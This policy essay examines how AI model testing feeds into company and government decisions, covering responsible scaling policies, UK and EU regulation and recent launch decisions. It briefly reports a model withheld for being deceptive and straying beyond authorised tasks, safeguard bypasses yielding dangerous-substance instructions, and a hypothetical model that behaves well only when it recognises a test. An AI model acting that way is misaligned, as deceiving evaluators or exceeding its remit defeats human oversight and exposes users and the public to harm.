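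An interviewee from a developer said that some companies avoided testing so that nobody could hold them accountable if flaws came to light later. An independent evaluator said that many companies test without first deciding what result would be acceptable, which leaves the decision to executives' judgement after they see the scores.

Jones, Hardalupas and Agnew concluded that worrying test results rarely stop a company or even slow it much. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the weights, code and training data of GPT-2 because it feared misuse, but it later rushed the far more capable GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to market. The conclusion may be slightly too pessimistic, because outsiders mostly see the models that companies release and seldom hear about those dropped after a bad test.

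The US Federal Trade Commission acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over a racially biased facial recognition system. It made the company delete its facial recognition models and the related data, and banned it from using the technology for five years. Jones, Hardalupas and Agnew think the commission could use the same power against the developer of a foundation model.

### Companies' promises to stop

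By 2024 several developers had begun writing rules for these decisions in advance. In a responsible scaling policy, a company states what level of dangerous capability its current protections can handle, and when it would stop deploying or scaling up its models until those protections improve. METR popularised the term. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework.

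The interviewees saw advantages in these policies. An employee who thinks a launch is too risky can cite a published rule instead of relying on personal opinion. Outsiders learn which dangers the company worries about, and governments could later turn the best rules into law.

Their doubts were mostly about whether the rules would bind anyone. One independent evaluator, P2, wanted companies to name the exact tests that would trigger a pause. OpenAI's framework described dangerous behaviour in broad terms but had no clear method for measuring it. P2 also expected competition to weaken the policies. To gain market share, a company might give more people access to a model with dangerous biological capabilities than its own policy allowed. P2 still wanted companies to adopt the policies, because a visible failure would show governments that self-regulation doesn't work.

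P15's more basic objection was that companies had defined "responsible" to suit themselves and that governments might adopt that definition without noticing.

"Under the radar?" reports that "many interviewees" thought the critical test would come when a company's own evaluation indicated that it should not go ahead, though the footnote cites only one, the independent consultant. Some interviewees expected that the company would at most delay. As of July 2024, no company had publicly faced that situation.

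OpenAI has since come closest. In September 2026, Reuters reported that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

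So a test result can stop a commercial launch, even less than a week after a rival has released a new model. The case is much weaker evidence that a result can stop development. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so its customers waited only weeks for a successor, roughly as the sceptics had predicted. But the delay still served its purpose if GPT-6.2 passed the tests that GPT-6.1 failed. To judge that, outsiders would need both sets of scores and the standard that OpenAI had set beforehand.

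In an odder case, Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The statement appeared in an amended S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. Anthropic based it on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because it counts either an observed or an expected speed-up.

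One doubt in 2024 was that nobody outside a company could tell when it had crossed one of its own thresholds, but in this case Anthropic announced that it had. Acting on a forecast also makes sense when tests are weak, because conclusive results may arrive too late. But no model failed a test, and the declaration is no evidence that Anthropic would halt a project if one did. Executives could also use a forecast to decide that a threshold hasn't been met.

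Even when a government tester finds a problem, the company still decides whether to release the model. In June 2026 a member of the House of Lords said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, including some that could give users instructions for producing dangerous substances. Anthropic had released the model "regardless", according to the exchange in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications*. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models before launch. Anthropic may have fixed the worst flaws before release, so the peer's account doesn't establish that it ignored the findings. AISI has found serious gaps in every leading model it has tested, and a rule that any such gap blocks a launch would block all of them, so somebody has to decide which flaws are bad enough to stop a launch.

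### Three uses for tests and five next steps

Jones, Hardalupas and Agnew ranked three ways in which regulators could use tests, starting with the most workable. The first is exploration, in which a regulator tests a new model without a specific concern in mind to see which risks deserve attention. A bad score doesn't trigger any action by itself. The second is investigation, in which the regulator already suspects a problem and designs a test to confirm or refute it. The interviewees didn't think the results would meet the standard for legal evidence, but a bad result could justify examining the company's internal data. The third and least workable is licensing, in which a developer would have to pass certain tests before it could release or sell a model.

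A made-up example shows why this order is sensible. Suppose 5 of 100 models are dangerous, and a test flags 4 of them along with 10% of the 95 safe ones. An investigator would then have a useful shortlist of 13 or 14 models, 4 of them dangerous. A licensing authority that relied on the test alone would ban 9 or 10 safe models and license a dangerous one.

The authors also proposed five steps:

- Regulators should spell out what they want to learn from tests, and evaluators should be open about what tests can't yet do.
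- Governments could keep some tests and datasets confidential, to limit gaming.
- They could require more public participation in designing tests and in deciding what follows from the results.
- Funders should pay for basic research, including work on tests that draw on how a model operates internally and tests that are less sensitive to wording.
- Governments should support independent evaluators with certification schemes and guaranteed access.

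"Under the radar?" advises policymakers to ask what a specific result would mean and what action they would take because of it. This first step takes the least effort and is possibly the most neglected. If nobody can answer those questions before the test, the result probably won't change much. Public participation has a similar problem. The report warns that volunteers may help to build tests in the false belief that a bad score will get a harmful product changed or withdrawn.

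### Defence in depth

"Under the radar?" recommends defence in depth, which means using several imperfect safeguards so that one catches what another misses. Even thorough tests would be only one part of this system. The report lists seven safeguards: binding codes of practice for developers, evaluations of training data, evaluations of models, evaluations of specific uses, legal audits, compulsory disclosure of failures, and monitoring of products on the market.

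How well safeguards work together depends on whether they miss the same failures. Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of failures. If their misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of failures get past all three, which is 10 out of 10,000. If they all miss the same failures, 10% get through, or 1,000 out of 10,000, and two of the safeguards add nothing.

Even a modest overlap in what the safeguards miss lets many more failures through. Suppose each of the three safeguards misses 10% of failures, and that half of these, 5% of all failures, are missed by all three while the rest are missed independently. Just over 5% of failures then get through, about fifty times as many as if all the misses were independent. A fourth safeguard with the same blind spot would hardly help.

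Several of the seven layers could share a blind spot. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test might pass the evaluations of the model and of a specific use, as well as any audit that relies on them. Incident reports and market monitoring draw on different evidence, so they seem the most likely to catch what tests miss. But they work only after people have started using the model. If its weights are already free to download, the developer can't recall it.

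### Whether immature tests can support a power to block

The Ada Lovelace Institute's position appears contradictory. Its July 2024 report ranks licensing as the least workable use of tests, but also calls for regulators to have the power to block models that appear unsafe. Two months earlier, in *Safety first?*, the institute had gone further and called a testing regime "only meaningful with pre-market approval powers underpinned by statute".

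That claim is too strong as stated. Testers don't need the power to block anything in order to explore, and exploration is the use the July report ranks highest. AISI's discovery that Mythos 5 would attack real people was valuable even though AISI couldn't have stopped a release.

The institute's better argument is about incentives. Many of the evaluators it spoke to said that current tests suit companies more than the public, and that commercial pressure leads developers to test for performance and for problems that could embarrass them. Drug companies may help to choose what a clinical trial measures, but the regulator decides whether the evidence is good enough for the drug to go on sale. The institute compares AISI's position to testing drugs by standards set by the manufacturer alone, with no power to refuse approval. On this view, it is a mistake to wait for good tests before granting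 such powers, because the powers would make companies develop good tests.

This is plausible, but in the same piece the institute points out a weakness in the comparison with medicines. Drug testers know fairly well who will take a drug and why. Legal pressure can make a company pay for a trial that researchers already know how to design. Nobody knows whether the same pressure would produce an adequate test for a model with thousands of uses. It would probably work better for the application tests that P15 proposed.

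Much of the contradiction disappears if a regulator can block models without having a duty to certify them. If a red team gets usable weapons instructions out of a model, the regulator could hold up the release until the company fixes the flaw, without ever approving the model as safe. A licence demands more, because it implies that the regulator thinks a model that passes is safe enough. The July report's request to block models that "appear unsafe" fits a power to block alone, while "pre-market approval" sounds like a licence.

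Some objections apply to both. Tests go out of date quickly, so a law that named particular benchmarks would soon be useless. Health regulators avoid this problem by putting the details in guidance they can easily update. Gaming is harder to prevent, because a developer has more reason to train for a test when failing it has legal consequences. A regulator will also sometimes hold up a safe model by mistake, which does more harm the longer the dispute lasts.

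One interviewee from a developer worried about small organisations that can build a model but can't afford to test it thoroughly. In 2024 testing was cheap compared with training, but that could change as more organisations become able to train models. On government spending, the institute noted that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year to run, and thought that regulating AI might cost more. It suggested raising money through fees or levies on industry.

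P15 raised the difficulty that a regulator setting the threshold for blocking a model has to decide, on the public's behalf, how much risk to accept. That is a political question, and more money doesn't resolve it.

### Laws and commitments since 2024

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them for "systemic risks", and the EU's new AI Office can run evaluations of its own. The European Commission can demand access to a model, ask the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine a developer that refuses. As adopted, the Act set the developers' duties to begin in August 2025 and the fines in August 2026. Developers don't need the Commission's approval before they release a model, so its powers are closer to those of an investigator than those of a licensing body.

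The United States has relied on voluntary commitments. Companies signed a set of them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump on 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* in November.) Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know which standards to apply. The companies also hire the auditors themselves, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient.

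The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 is weaker still. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the text has no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A signatory could therefore release a model after a bad test result without clearly breaking a promise.

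### Britain's argument over a law

In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute called for a dedicated British regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when someone identifies a harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The institute praised AISI's technical capacity but said AISI was disconnected from regulatory action. In 2024 it had wanted AISI itself to have blocking powers, alongside regulators of particular industries. A separate regulator would let AISI keep some distance from enforcement, which might make companies more willing to work with it.

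Two months before that, the institute had published *Measuring Up*, about AI in public services. It complained that the government lacks ways to measure whether AI oversight works, as Horton (2026) summarises in *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*. The same question would apply to the regulator the institute wants.

Ministers have wavered over new regulatory powers. In October 2025 Baroness Lloyd was asked whether AISI would get binding regulatory functions. She replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) reproduces the answer). In the summer of 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the government would consider regulation to force testing if it began to seem useful, according to ITPro's *Reports: UK could consider regulation amidst growing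 'rogue AI' concerns*. By September ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to systems posing serious national security risks, as Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*.

On 12 October the government announced in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that it would extend pilots that had used AI to find and fix over 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems, plan for serious incidents involving AI agents, and look at how companies could report near misses. Narayan told developers not to release a system if they couldn't adequately control its risks, but none of these measures gave AISI a way to enforce that.

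A week later ministers tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Its critics saw it as a large grab for power. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) wrote that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models, and impose sanctions on those that refused. A developer could be covered if, for example, an energy company used its model. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes what seems to be the same amendment more modestly, as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Secondary legislation and consultation would follow. Both descriptions could be right, since ministers often take broad powers and fill in the details later.

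The amendment did not settle the matter. In mid-November Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that AISI still had no legal power to make companies share their models. The next day the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in Britain's rules, including the lack of statutory access to models, compulsory incident reporting and powers to restrict or halt deployment. The list overlaps heavily with the institute's demands, though this doesn't show that the institute influenced the committee.

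On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty of independent testing before release. He told the BBC that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it acted alone (Constantin 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Officials also feared that AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The institute made much the same point in 2024, suggesting that access for testers could be a condition of operating in a market of nearly 70 million people.

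The disagreement is therefore largely about what companies would do if Britain passed a law, and there is a little evidence on that. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Britain had no frontier AI law, so such a law can't explain its 7%. If the AI Act accounted for the whole difference between Britain and the EU, it would have affected about 4 releases in 100. That would be a fairly small loss, unless those four are the most capable models, which AISI most needs to test. A British law might also lead companies to delay or withhold more releases than the European one, because they have less to lose by leaving a smaller market.
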